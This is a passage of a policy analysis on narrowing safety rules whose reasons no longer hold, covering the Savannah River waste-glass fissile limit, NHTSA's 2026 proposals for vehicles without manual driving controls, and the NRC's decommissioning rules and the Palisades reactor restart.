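The limit became a much bigger problem when the site considered the Accelerated Basin De-inventory programme, which would dissolve spent fuel from research reactors and send the solution to the waste tanks without first recovering the uranium. Much more fissile uranium would then end up in the glass. Crawford and colleagues cite a forecast that the programme would require about 5,000 extra canisters with the limit at 897 g/m³, but only about 520 at 2,500 g/m³.

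A limit less than three times as high cuts the number of extra canisters almost tenfold because the plant has to fill many canisters anyway, and these have room for some of the uranium. If fissile content were the only constraint, the calculation would be:

extra canisters = M / (L × V) − N

M is the total fissile mass, L is the limit, V is the volume of glass in one canister, and N is the number of canisters the plant needs for its other waste. A negative result means the plant needs no extra canisters. Suppose a plant needs 100 canisters for its other waste and has 280 grams of fissile material. If each canister may hold 1 gram, the plant needs 280 canisters, or 180 extra. If each may hold 2.8 grams, the original 100 are enough.

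An additional 5,000 canisters would be more than Savannah River has filled since 1996. The plant's record for a single year is 341, so filling them would take over 14 years at that rate. They also would not fit in the site's storage. Chew and colleagues put the combined capacity of its two storage buildings at about 9,200 canisters, even after operators convert every position to hold two, and the site expects to fill about 7,700 without the 5,000.

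The Department of Energy also says in *Savannah River Site’s Latest Liquid Waste System Plan Calls for Fewer Canisters* (2026) that handling and storing fewer canisters reduces the risk to workers and the public. The department is promoting its own plan, but the claim is reasonable because workers have to fill, seal, clean and move every canister.

The department wanted tests on real waste before it would allow the higher loading. Crawford and colleagues made two glasses from radioactive material in a shielded laboratory. One contained 525 g/m³ of fissile material and the other 2,670 g/m³, slightly above the proposed limit. Both passed the durability test easily. The plant's models predicted a boron release of 0.61 g/L for the ordinary glass and 0.34 g/L for the richer one, and the measurements agreed.

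The margins were smaller for the melter limits. The temperature at which crystals start to form rose from 917 to 996 °C, against a maximum of 1,050 °C, and the viscosity rose from 67 to 94 poise, against a maximum of 110. These values are also predictions from the plant's models, and both glasses met the limits. But the increases suggest that a plant adding more dissolved fuel might reach a process-based limit long before the durability limit.

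### Testing against a generic repository

These tests showed that the plant could make the richer glass and that the glass resists water, but they could not show that a repository would accept it. The main objection to dropping repository criteria is that the next repository may need them. By then the glass will be inside welded steel canisters, roughly 1.8 tonnes in each, and nobody can realistically remake it. Price, Alsaed and colleagues (2022), in *Results of Re-evaluation of FEPs Related to Implementing the ABD Glass Program*, expected that 3,600 to 4,500 canisters could have the higher fissile content.

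Waiting for a new site does not avoid the problem, because the plant keeps pouring glass in the meantime. Glass poured under an unnecessary limit is just as permanent, and it needs space in a repository. The Yucca Mountain application allotted 9,334 places to defence waste glass from all the department's sites. The 5,000 extra canisters would have filled more than half of them, so a limit meant to protect the repository could have made disposal considerably harder.

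Price and colleagues tried to answer this question for Sandia National Laboratories without waiting for a site. They tested the richer glass against two hypothetical repositories, one similar to Yucca Mountain and one generic. Yucca Mountain already had a complete set of safety analyses, including a long list of features, events and processes that could affect a repository, such as water seeping into the tunnels, earthquakes, volcanic eruptions, and people accidentally drilling into the waste. The analysts could therefore identify the items the richer glass would affect and re-examine only those.

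The analysts considered the periods before and after closure separately. Before closure, the main concerns are criticality and accidents while workers handle the canisters. For the period after closure, the analysts also had to consider how the glass might interact with other waste. The Yucca Mountain design put canisters of glass in the same package as spent fuel, so they examined the richer glass next to several kinds of fuel.

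They did not expect the new glass to change the earlier conclusion that a repository like Yucca Mountain would meet the regulations. They reached the same conclusion for a fully generic repository before closure. For the generic repository after closure, they said only that they had identified no concerns. This is a weaker claim, because a generic repository has no specific rock or groundwater to test the glass against.

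The result also depends on the analysts' assumptions that future regulations would resemble those for Yucca Mountain and that the canisters would keep the same wall thickness and weight. They had no data on how the programme would affect two of the heat-producing radioactive substances, although they saw no reason to expect a large change. The wall-thickness assumption matters if the plant changes more than one criterion. Price and colleagues' result supports richer glass in the existing canister, but it doesn't cover the thinner-walled canister that Ray and colleagues describe.

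A generic repository is therefore more useful for judging some criteria than others. It works well when the answer would be similar at any plausible site, which may be true of the fissile limit if the safety margin is large. It would be a poor basis for relaxing the durability limit, because the effect of less durable glass depends heavily on how much water reaches it and what that water contains. Reviewers could partly address this by assessing the glass at several hypothetical sites, including the wettest one anyone is likely to choose.

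### After the increase

In April 2022, two months after Price and colleagues' report, the department raised the limit to 2,500 g/m³, starting with Sludge Batch 11. Johnson confirms that the old limit still applied to Sludge Batch 10. The plant expects to start processing Sludge Batch 11 in 2027, so by then it may have followed the 2007 estimate for almost two decades.

The figure of 2,500 g/m³ predates the new tests. Ray and colleagues mentioned it in 2013 as the limit in the department's specifications and linked it to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency's inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, so the number may have had little to do with preventing a chain reaction. The later work gave reasons to think glass at 2,500 g/m³ would be safe, but it didn't establish that as the highest safe value.

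The new limit did not last long either. Chew and colleagues reported in January 2026 that the glass may now exceed 2,500 g/m³, which they call the previous federal repository limit. The plant instead controls fissile material through its own criticality safety assessment, which sets separate limits for fissile uranium and total plutonium. If a batch does not meet them, operators add depleted uranium, which contains very little fissile uranium. The plan records this change as complete in one short entry that does not explain why a repository could accept the glass.

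The sorting test would now class the fissile limits as process-based, provided that the assessment rests on how the plant handles the waste. That is a better basis than an estimate in an old application, but it may not cover what happens after disposal. *A Criticality Assessment of Vitrified Weapons* describes how groundwater could gradually carry away the neutron-absorbing substances in the glass, leaving fissile material behind. The danger lasts a very long time because plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years and decays into uranium-235, which is also fissile and has a half-life of 704 million years.

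Depleted uranium should help with this, because groundwater cannot easily separate it from fissile uranium. Gadolinium, the neutron absorber that Crawford and colleagues added to their test glass, has different chemistry and could move separately. An assessment of the plant would have no reason to consider this difference, since both work while the waste is in the tanks. Anyone relying on the new limits for disposal would therefore need a separate analysis of the glass after burial. Price and colleagues have made a start, but they assumed a maximum of 2,500 g/m³.

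The programme that prompted the increase has ended. *Liquid Waste System Plan Revision 24.1* (Chew, Jung and Wells, 2026), published in April, says that the site will go back to recovering uranium from the spent fuel and that this should save about 150 canisters. The department confirmed the decision in July. The January plan projected that most of the fissile material in future batches would come from the programme, so later batches should contain much less fissile material.

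This does not justify bringing back the 897 g/m³ limit. The programme gave the department a reason to pay for tests of richer glass, but the case for that glass's safety rests on the tests and analyses. These remain valid for the glass they covered, whether or not the site makes much of it.

Sludge Batch 11 is harder to judge. It had received about 480 kg of dissolved waste from the programme before the decision to stop, along with dissolved fuel from another source. It will also contain most of the plutonium-239 that the site expects to discard this way, whereas Crawford and colleagues raised the fissile content of their test glass with uranium-235. Ray and colleagues report encouraging experiments on much higher plutonium loadings, but they used hafnium as a substitute for the plutonium. The site checks every batch before processing it, so it can still adjust the recipe for Sludge Batch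 11 until the plant starts pouring the glass.

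## Narrowing a rule to the cases where its reason holds: vehicles without drivers

Human drivers are disappearing from American roads gradually, whereas the waste glass at Savannah River lost its destination all at once because the Department of Energy had planned to send every canister to the same repository. Mondaq's *The Road Ahead For Driverless Vehicles* reports that the US Department of Transportation, in a strategy published in September 2026, anticipates a long period in which human-driven and automated vehicles share the road. During that period, a rule that helps drivers will be useful in only some vehicles, so regulators need to narrow it to those that still have drivers.

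### Finding the driver in the standards

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the same department, writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), which set minimum requirements for new vehicles. Many of these standards mention the driver, whom the regulations define as the occupant sitting immediately behind the steering controls. A car without a steering wheel has no driver in this sense, even if somebody sits in the front left seat, so its manufacturer cannot comply with a rule that a display must be in the driver's view.

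In 2016 the Volpe Center, a research centre within the department, scanned the standards in two ways. In one scan, it looked for explicit or implicit references to a driver, including the driver's seat and any control or display that a driver must be able to reach or see, and found them in many standards. In the other, it took possible designs for automated vehicles and looked for standards that each design might have difficulty meeting. NHTSA (2018) reprinted the summary and the list of standards when it asked the public about barriers to testing and certifying such vehicles.

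Researchers at Virginia Tech then examined the standards in more detail for NHTSA, covering 12 in their first volume and 18 in their second. They read both the regulations and the procedures that NHTSA's compliance staff use to test vehicles, and suggested ways to reword both. This matters because a requirement can make sense for a driverless vehicle even when its test procedure needs somebody to press a pedal. The whole project covered 81 standards in four volumes, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment*.

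A provision that refers to the driver needs review, but not necessarily removal. To decide whether to remove it, NHTSA asks what safety need the provision served and whether a vehicle without a driver still has that need. This is close to the first question of the sorting test for the glass criteria.

### A condition that anyone can check

NHTSA (2022) adapted its rules on crashworthiness, which is how well a vehicle protects people in a crash, to vehicles without manual controls. Passengers need this protection whoever is driving, so the agency kept the existing text where it could. It excluded vehicles designed to carry no people, such as delivery vehicles with space only for parcels. It left unconventional seating, such as rear-facing seats, for further research.

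The 2022 rule changed 13 standards and defined "manually operated driving controls." Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) calls this definition the linchpin of the later work. The term means a system of controls that an occupant uses to steer the vehicle or control its speed, continuously and in real time. The controls count if they are positioned so that an occupant could use them, even if nobody is doing so.

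The exceptions therefore depend on what is in the vehicle, not on who is driving at the time. This avoids the weakness in van Lamsweerde and Letier's reactor example, where an operator had to press one button to turn an exception on and another to turn it off. An inspector can see whether a car has a steering wheel. Some vehicles can fold their controls away and drive themselves, and Hogan Lovells' *NHTSA issues occupant protection safety standards for automated driving system equipped vehicles* explains that the manufacturer has to certify these in both modes.

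In 2026 NHTSA published five proposals that use the definition:

| Month | Standard | What a vehicle without manual controls would no longer need | What it would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 102, transmissions | A display of the gear positions | Everything else in the standard |
| March | 103 and 104, windshields | Systems for defrosting, defogging, wiping and washing | Nothing in these two standards |
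| April | 110, tyres | A placard on the "driver's side" | The same placard on the left side |
| June | 135, brakes | Foot and hand controls for the brakes | The same stopping distances |
| October | 108, lamps | Manual switches for turn signals, hazard lights and headlamp beams | The lamps themselves |

The change to the tyre placard is a substitution, although Sidley describes the first four standards in the table as a series of exceptions. Whoever inflates the tyres or loads the vehicle still needs the information, and only the phrase "driver's side" has lost its meaning. NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 110 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* would name the left side instead.

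### Nine words about gears

Standard 102 requires manufacturers to show drivers the gear positions and the selected gear. A driver who mistakes reverse for drive could hit someone. NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026) concludes that the need for this display disappears when an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that drive the vehicle, stores the gear position and shifts gears itself.

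The agency also argues that the display has no inherent safety benefit for other people in or near the vehicle, because it shows only the current gear and not what the vehicle will do next. This is mostly convincing, although a passenger about to step out might want to know that the vehicle is in park. Manufacturers could still provide a display for this purpose.

Under Standard 102, manufacturers already don't have to show the gears when the ignition is in a position used only for starting. NHTSA would add "or in a vehicle without manually operated driving controls" to this exception. The duty to provide a display and the rules on starting the engine and on braking through the transmission would stay the same. A car with a steering wheel and pedals would still need the display even if its ADS did all the driving.

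Drafting the change as a conditional exception also helps with unforeseen designs. If NHTSA had rewritten the standard to cover only "human-driven vehicles", an unusual vehicle might fall outside it by accident. With an exception, the full standard applies to any vehicle that doesn't meet the condition.

The nine words are slightly broader than NHTSA's reasoning, which depends on an ADS handling the gears. They don't mention an ADS, so a vehicle that someone steers remotely would also seem to qualify. That person could still choose the wrong gear, but a display inside the empty vehicle wouldn't help them, so the gap does little harm here. The same wording could matter more in another standard.

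When NHTSA announced these plans, its chief counsel said in *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Advances AV Framework* that removing such requirements would "reduce costs and enhance safety". NHTSA makes a weaker claim in its proposal for Standard 102. It expects no harm to safety, and it gives no figure for the savings because it cannot yet say how many vehicles the change would affect.

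### Whether a wiper serves anyone but the driver

NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 103 and FMVSS No. 104* (2026) goes further and would exclude vehicles without manual controls from both windshield standards entirely, in the section of each standard that defines which vehicles it covers. The agency reasons that both standards are based on the assumption that a person needs a clear view through the windshield to drive safely.

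NHTSA says that manufacturers of vehicles without drivers may want to keep wipers for passengers' visibility, awareness and comfort, but would not have to meet the federal performance requirements. Those requirements would suit passengers badly anyway, because Standard 104 divides the windshield into areas based on angles from the driver's presumed eye position, and then sets how much of each area the wipers must clear. If regulators decided that someone in the back seat needed a clear view, they would have to define new areas.

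A passenger getting out needs to know whether a cyclist is coming. NHTSA expects manufacturers to meet this need with either a view outside or sensors that warn of hazards. A windshield wiper does little to help someone looking out of a side window, so removing it should not make getting out much more dangerous.

Wiper requirements are harder to narrow because a vehicle without a driver still needs a clear view of the road. If the purpose is to let a human driver see, it disappears with the driver, but if it is to let whoever or whatever is driving see, it remains, and the sensors of an automated driving system (ADS) need something equivalent to a wiper. The durability test for waste glass depended in the same way on how broadly the reviewer described the use.

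NHTSA recognises this need but proposes no new standard for it, warning instead that a manufacturer's failure to monitor its sensors and clear obstructions from them could be a safety defect and lead to a recall. This protection is weaker in one respect, because Standard 104 sets a test that wipers must pass, while no federal figure specifies how clear a sensor must stay in heavy rain. Investigators may discover that a sensor does not stay clear enough only after vehicles are on the road.

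A performance rule for sensors would be hard to write because cameras and radar respond differently to dirt and water. MEMA (2026), an association of vehicle suppliers, asked NHTSA to keep its changes neutral between technologies. Its members sell both traditional visibility systems and sensors, so they have a commercial interest in this, but the principle is sound. A rule that set how well the system must detect things in bad weather would let manufacturers choose how to keep it working.

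The proposal would also change the standards for ordinary cars, because NHTSA used the same document to update test methods from the 1960s. For example, the current washer test uses a wet mixture of dust and water, while the proposed one lets a salty mixture dry on the windshield first and allows 5 wiper cycles instead of 10 to clear it. NHTSA says these updates are unrelated to the exceptions. Combining them complicates the timing, because manufacturers need time to prepare for new tests. NHTSA proposed that the windshield changes take effect 180 days after a final rule, but suggested that the gear display exception could apply immediately.

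### Keeping the stopping distance without the pedal

Standard 135, which has governed the brakes of cars and light trucks since 1995, contains equipment rules and performance rules. An equipment rule requires a particular device. Chemical Facility Security News' *OMB Approves NHTSA FMVSS 135 ADS NPMR* (2026) quotes the one at issue: "The service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control." A performance rule requires a result, such as stopping within a certain distance, and lets the manufacturer choose the device.

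For vehicles without manual controls, NHTSA would drop the equipment rule and rely on the performance rule. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs* says these vehicles must meet the same stopping distances through alternative tests, while cars with manual controls must meet all existing requirements.

The performance rule has to change because testers currently measure stopping distance from the point where someone applies force to the pedal. Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that, for a driverless vehicle, NHTSA would measure it from the point where the ADS transmits the command to brake. NHTSA would also expand the definition of a brake control to include a part such as an actuator, which turns that command into physical force.

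NHTSA regards the two measurements as functionally equivalent. They are equivalent as tests of the brakes, since neither includes the time it takes to notice a hazard. But at 100 km/h a car covers about 28 metres per second, so an ADS that takes half a second longer to recognise a pedestrian needs another 14 metres to stop, and the brake test would not show it.

The old standard didn't cover the driver's reactions either, but states test people before letting them drive. NHTSA says it is separately developing performance requirements for automated vehicles in real driving situations. However, on the day it published the brake proposal, it withdrew a plan for a voluntary programme to evaluate these vehicles. Until the new requirements exist, a vehicle could pass every test in Standard 135 even if its ADS brakes too late.

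### Who must be able to stop the vehicle

A brake pedal can become harmful when nobody is supposed to drive. Crowell points out that a passenger could press it accidentally or deliberately and interfere with the ADS. A child who did this on a motorway might cause a crash. But the pedal lets a person stop the vehicle when its software has failed to detect a hazard, even if that person is not the driver.

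Manufacturers could offer passengers a stop button that signals the automated driving system to pull over safely. The button probably would not count as a manually operated driving control, because pressing it once is not sustained control of the vehicle's speed. An emergency brake pedal is harder to classify, since the definition covers control of speed as well as steering. If the pedal counted as a driving control, the vehicle would lose its exceptions for wipers and the gear display. The definition could therefore discourage manufacturers from keeping a pedal as a backup.

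A stop button that works through the automated driving system (ADS) would not help if the ADS had failed. Rescuers might face a similar problem after a crash. A firefighter may want to secure a damaged vehicle on a slope, but the proposal would remove the requirement for a hand or foot control for the parking brake. That control may have helped rescuers even if regulators had only drivers in mind. A reviewer should ask fire crews whether they use it before concluding that only drivers need it.

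NHTSA proposes some protection against relying on people outside the vehicle. On-board systems would have to control the brakes, so a manufacturer could not build a vehicle that brakes only when it receives a signal from elsewhere.

The agency would also move the brake warning light so that passengers in every seat can see it. A driver who sees the warning can slow down and pull over, but a passenger can only refuse to start the journey or try to get the vehicle to stop. If a fault develops on the road, whether the ADS detects it and responds therefore matters much more than whether passengers see the light.

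### Objections and answers

NHTSA had received 61 comments on the brake proposal when it extended the comment period to 26 August 2026, according to The Brake Report. TTD (2026), a group of transport unions, urged NHTSA to withdraw the proposal. TTD wrote in its headline that the rule would remove "brake requirements" for some vehicles, which is too broad because the stopping-distance requirements would remain. But keeping them does not address the concern that nobody in the vehicle could apply the brakes.

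Technology companies have been more favourable. The Consumer Technology Association's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS) Modernization* (2026) supports the changes on gears, windshields and tyre placards.

NHTSA's October proposal would let manufacturers fit cyan lamps to show that an ADS is driving, and would set requirements for the lamps only if a vehicle has them. Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026) reports that NHTSA expects the lamps to help emergency crews and police, and cites a survey in which over 80% of drivers wanted to be able to identify automated vehicles. Maxim Vovenko, whose comment appears in Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles*, warned that some drivers might cut in front of vehicles they can identify as automated because they expect them to brake. Because the lamps would be optional, police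 could not assume that a vehicle without one has a human driver.

NHTSA normally responds to comments when it issues a final rule, so its position on these objections comes mainly from the proposals. Its general answer is that it can still investigate unsafe vehicles and oversee recalls. These powers let it act on problems that the standards miss, but a manufacturer can't learn from them in advance what passengers or rescuers need.

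### Proposals that look like completed changes

The 2022 crashworthiness rule is final, but the 2026 changes still appeared to be proposals at the end of the year. Legal 500's review of 19 November mentions no final rule on any of them, although it concentrates on the autumn's announcements. Some coverage suggests otherwise, such as Claims Journal's *NHTSA Dropping Manual Brake Pedal Requirement for Fully Automated Vehicles* (2026), which appeared on 25 June, a day before NHTSA formally published the brake proposal. The agency's own announcement adds to this impression by saying that the update "removes" the requirement, although it also says that the rulemaking has only begun.

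A manufacturer that believed the headline could build a car it is not allowed to sell. Until a final rule takes effect, it needs an exemption to sell a car without a brake pedal, and exemptions allow a manufacturer to sell at most 2,500 non-compliant vehicles a year. NHTSA says individual exemptions may no longer be necessary once it has finished changing the standards.

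## Reducing requirements in stages and restoring them: shut-down nuclear reactors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American power reactors, also wants to replace individual exemptions with a general rule. It first told its staff to write one for closed reactors in 1999, but none is in force yet. Meanwhile, owners have asked plant by plant for exemptions from rules written for running reactors. The main remaining hazard at a closed reactor shrinks at a rate that engineers can calculate, so regulators can lift requirements in stages. They may also have to restore them if the owner decides to reopen, as happened at the Palisades plant in Michigan.

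### What ends and what remains

A running reactor sustains a chain reaction that produces large amounts of heat. Many of its safety requirements exist to control the reaction, carry the heat away, and contain radioactive material if something fails. When the operator permanently stops the reaction and moves the fuel out of the reactor vessel, some accidents become impossible. For example, a broken pipe can no longer drain the cooling water from around fuel in the vessel.

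The fuel is still dangerous because its radioactive atoms keep decaying and giving off heat, so operators store it in a pool of circulating water before moving it to dry casks. In *Regulatory Improvements for Production and Utilization Facilities Transitioning to Decommissioning*, a 2024 draft final rule, the NRC's staff say that workers could drop fuel or a cask during this period, or radioactive gas could leak from the waste system. But the staff say that within a few months of shutdown, no accident that a plant's design has to allow for could still expose people outside the site to doses high enough for the government to advise protective action, such as evacuation.

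A much less likely accident could do so. If a severe earthquake or a dropped cask drained the pool, the fuel might heat up until its cladding, the zirconium alloy tubes around it, caught fire and released radioactive material. Emergency planners need to know how long this would take. A simplified version of the calculation is:

t = C × (900 − T) / P

Here t is the time available, C is the energy needed to warm the fuel and its racks by one degree, T is the starting temperature in °C, and P is the heat the fuel gives off each second. The staff expect radioactive material to start escaping at about 900 °C. The formula assumes the fuel loses no heat to air or to any remaining water. P falls as the fuel decays, and halving P doubles the time available.

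The staff treat 10 hours as long enough for workers to restore cooling or for officials to protect the public. They calculated that fuel allows this much time 10 months after shutdown in a boiling-water reactor and 16 months in a pressurised-water reactor, the two common American designs. They based these figures on the hottest bundle of fuel.

The NRC had already used 10 hours in a 1982 rule about new reactors running tests at low power, so the number started as a judgement about a different situation. The staff then checked it for closed reactors. They studied how long workers would need to respond to a draining pool and found that in many cases the workers would probably prevent the fuel from overheating. They also estimated that, after a fire started, doses outside the site would take several more hours to reach the government's guideline levels. The 10-hour figure therefore has much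 better support than the fissile limit for the waste glass had when the Department of Energy imposed it.

### The underlying-purpose test

A closed reactor keeps its licence, so many rules for running reactors still apply to it. The owner can ask the NRC to amend the licence or to grant exemptions from the regulations. NRC's *Palisades Energy, LLC; Palisades Nuclear Plant; Exemption* (2025) summarises the conditions for an exemption, which are set out in section 50.12 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.12). An exemption must be lawful, pose no undue risk to public health and safety, and be consistent with national defence and security. It also requires one of the special circumstances listed in the regulation, such as that applying the rule in this case would not serve the rule's underlying purpose or is not necessary to achieve it.

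A rule does not serve its purpose if following it achieves nothing, as with an alarm for low water in a reactor vessel that is now empty. A rule is unnecessary if something else already achieves its purpose. For example, sirens around a closed plant would still help officials warn people, but the NRC has accepted that 10 hours is enough time to warn them in other ways. An owner who argues that a rule is unnecessary needs stronger evidence, because the rule may still do some good.

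The separate condition about undue risk gives some protection when a rule has an unrecorded benefit, like the batch numbers on the bakery's coating tins, but only if someone notices the benefit.

For exemptions from emergency planning rules, the NRC has asked owners to show three things:

- No accident that the plant's design has to allow for would exceed the guideline doses at the site boundary.
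- The fuel would take at least 10 hours to reach 900 °C if the pool lost all its water.
- The plant has equipment and procedures for dealing with worse accidents.

The NRC continued to handle closures individually, partly because it expected few of them. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it moved staff from the proposed rule to security work. In a 2002 memorandum, staff justified this partly by saying that nobody expected more permanent shutdowns in the foreseeable future. No reactor closed permanently between 1998 and 2013, but then four closed in a single year with little warning. By 2021, 12 had closed since 2013, and the NRC was granting similarly worded exemptions to one owner after another.

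### Four levels of emergency planning

The 2024 draft would let owners move through four levels without applying for exemptions each time. Each level has a physical condition.

| Level | Condition | Main emergency requirements that end | Main emergency requirements that stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The reactor has stopped for good and all fuel is out of the vessel | Alarm thresholds and emergency posts that concern only the reactor; updates to evacuation time estimates | Plans and exercises for the surrounding area, public warning systems, plans for an armed attack |
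| 2 | Fuel in the pool would take at least 10 hours to reach 900 °C without water | Radiation emergency plans for the surrounding area, planning zones of about 10 and 50 miles, public warning systems | A plan for the site, monitoring of any release, agreements with fire, police and ambulance services |
| 3 | All fuel is in dry storage | Requirements for fuel in the pool | A plan for the dry storage site |
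| 4 | All fuel has left the site | The emergency plan | No emergency plan, although contaminated buildings and waste may remain |

Little changes at Level 1, because the fuel could still catch fire within 10 hours. The staff drop the requirement to update evacuation estimates, because an update can take several months and the plant then has to wait another 180 days before using it. By then, the plant may have reached Level 2. The existing estimates stay in the emergency plan.

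Some requirements change instead of ending. A running plant must be able to assess and declare an emergency within 15 minutes and notify state and local officials within another 15. At Level 2, the draft allows 60 minutes for each step. This requirement is mixed under the sorting test for the glass criteria. Firefighters still need to know about an emergency, but the 15-minute limit was based on how fast accidents can develop in a running reactor.

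The draft also lets an owner move to Level 2 after a set period, normally 10 or 16 months, without submitting its own temperature calculation. These periods rest on a staff calculation that covers only fuel with zirconium cladding and a burnup (the energy it has produced for its weight) of up to 72 gigawatt-days per tonne. Owners of other fuel would need approval for a different period. The period starts on the day the reactor stops, so the staff would treat a change to the certified date as significant safety information.

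Many commenters on an earlier version wanted formal planning for the surrounding area to continue until all the fuel was in dry storage. The staff replied that the comments generally contained no supporting information they had not already considered. The 10-hour calculation uses cautious assumptions about how quickly fuel heats up, but it does not show that a county can organise an evacuation it has never rehearsed. Local officials would rely on general emergency plans, and van Lamsweerde would class the belief that officials would use those plans successfully as an expectation.

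Sabotage is another weak point. The NRC's 2001 study of pool accidents did not cover an attack that scattered radioactive material directly. The staff acknowledge this gap when they keep the plans for an armed attack at Level 1, but they drop those plans at Level 2 and keep only emergency triggers for other security events. They also cite work by Sandia National Laboratories showing that extra cooling measures are effective if a pool is damaged, but the public cannot check that work because it contains sensitive security information. Keeping the plans until Level 3 would cost more but would rely less on such studies.

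The staff expected the whole draft to save between $4.6 million and $17.1 million, depending on the discount rate. That is modest for an industry-wide change, so predictability may be a better reason to adopt the rule. Owners and neighbours would know in advance which requirements will end and when. However, people near some closing plants have used the individual applications to request hearings, and a general rule would give them fewer opportunities to do so.

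### Security, insurance and drug testing

The draft treats security in a similar way. Once the fuel is out of the vessel, the security programme no longer has to prevent damage to the reactor core or protect the control room as a "vital area". The site still needs security because somebody could attack the fuel. When all the fuel is in dry storage, the owner can switch to the security rules for stored fuel.

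At Level 2, the required insurance falls to $50 million for damage on the site and $100 million for liability outside it. The NRC's general drug and alcohol testing programme already stops applying to most reactors when they formally enter decommissioning, and the draft would extend this to reactors with a newer kind of licence. Parts of the programme would continue, to protect against sabotage by employees.

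The review also found that the cybersecurity regulation ends too early. Furstenau (2024), then acting head of the NRC's staff, explains in the draft's covering paper that the regulation stops applying when a reactor enters decommissioning. Older licences contain a separate condition that keeps a cybersecurity plan in place, but the newer kind does not. The draft would therefore continue the regulation until Level 2 for every reactor. For reactors with the newer licences, this would add a requirement during the months when the fuel could still heat up quickly.

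### A final rule that never took effect

The 2024 draft is not law, though a reader could easily think it is because it is labeled a final rule and mostly uses the present tense. The NRC never issued it, and the space for its effective date is still blank. The staff sent it to the commissioners in January 2024. Two years later, NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026) listed 31 August 2026 as the publication date.

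The commissioners instead approved the staff's request to withdraw the draft final rule, as Safford (2026) recorded on 11 June in *Staff Requirements Memorandum SECY-24-0011*. They did so because the NRC was writing other rules under Executive Order 14300, a presidential order to reform the agency, and they expected those rules to affect the draft. They told the staff to provide another draft final rule within six months of completing those rules, and to justify any departure from the original intent.

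Several of the 2026 proposals overlap with the draft:

- In June, the NRC proposed new NRC security rules for power reactors and spent fuel storage.
- In July, it published a proposal on reactor licensing that would make NRC performance-based emergency planning available to all reactor types. Nuclear News' *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026) adds that it covers how applicants for new reactors guarantee the money for decommissioning.
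- In September, it proposed changes to the time that owners have to finish decommissioning.

The September proposal would keep the 60-year deadline for power reactors but accept more reasons for extending it. According to Nuclear News' *NRC proposes rule for decommissioning timelines, groundwater protection* (2026), the NRC set the deadline in 1988 to allow 50 years for radioactivity to decay and 10 for dismantling, with extensions only when necessary to protect public health and safety. The NRC estimates that each exemption request avoided would save the owner $5,920 and the agency $39,500, so the agency bears most of the cost of these requests.

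The four levels are still not in force, so owners of closing reactors still have to apply for exemptions. The commissioners asked for the draft back, which suggests they don't expect the other rules to replace it entirely. On the February schedule, the NRC would have finished the last of those rules in December 2026, making the new draft due by June 2027. But the proposals on reactor licensing and decommissioning times both appeared months later than planned, so the draft could easily be late too.

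### Closing and reopening Palisades

Palisades has one pressurised-water reactor on the shore of Lake Michigan. Its owner, Entergy, told the NRC in January 2017 that it would shut the reactor down permanently by October 2018, but later that year postponed this to May 2022. The reactor shut down on 20 May 2022. Workers had removed all its fuel by 10 June, and Entergy certified this to the NRC on 13 June. Once the NRC put the certifications on file, 10 CFR 50.82(a)(2) barred anyone from running the reactor or putting fuel in it. Holtec then took over the plant to decommission it.

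Holtec began discussing a restart with the NRC in early 2023. It proposed restoring the requirements that had applied just before the shutdown, and submitted six requests between September 2023 and May 2024.

| Date of request | What Holtec asked the NRC to approve |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Withdrawal of the shutdown certifications, so that the reactor could contain fuel and run |
| December 2023 | Transfer of operating authority from Holtec's decommissioning company to Palisades Energy |
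| December 2023 | Technical specifications for a running reactor |
| February 2024 | Administrative controls for a running reactor |
| May 2024 | An emergency plan for a running reactor |
| May 2024 | A revised analysis of a break in the main steam line |

The NRC approved all six together in July 2025, and they were to take effect on 25 August, 23 months after the first request and three years and three months after the reactor stopped. The change restored the plant's legal status as an operating reactor, but the plant could not have generated electricity that day because the reactor vessel had to be empty of fuel until then.

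The exemptions that Palisades had received as a closed plant also had to end, because a running reactor would not meet the conditions that justified them. Holtec's September 2023 request named four, which covered who could suspend security measures in severe weather, which records the plant had to keep, the use of decommissioning money to manage spent fuel, and the reduced emergency plan. In October 2024 Holtec added two exemptions on insurance, one for liability outside the site and one for damage on it. The NRC cancelled all six. Its notice doesn't explain why Holtec left out the insurance exemptions at first. If nobody had noticed them, the reactor could have restarted with the reduced insurance allowed for a closed plant.

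The 2024 draft covers the subjects of five of these six exemptions, but not the use of decommissioning money to manage spent fuel. If it had been in force, the NRC would have had fewer individual permissions to find and cancel, but Palisades would still have needed a full emergency plan and people trained to carry it out.

### How the NRC justified the restart

To let Palisades reopen, the NRC again used the underlying-purpose test, applying it to the ban on running the reactor. It reasoned that the shutdown certifications exist to tell the agency and the public about the owner's plans and to set a date for changing inspections, fees and requirements. It concluded that preventing Holtec from leaving the decommissioning process would not serve those purposes.

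This explains the certifications better than it explains the ban. The ban's more obvious purpose is to stop an owner from running a reactor after dropping the requirements that make it safe to run. At Palisades the NRC achieved that purpose by restoring those requirements at the same time as it lifted the ban, and it made clear that the exemption alone did not authorise operation. Its decision was therefore sounder than its explanation of the rule's purpose.

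The agency also argued that nothing in the records behind the ban showed that anyone had meant it to be irreversible. This is weak evidence, because the people who wrote those records may never have imagined a restart. But in May 2021, a year before Palisades closed, the commissioners refused a petition to write special criteria for reopening retired reactors and said owners could apply under the existing rules.

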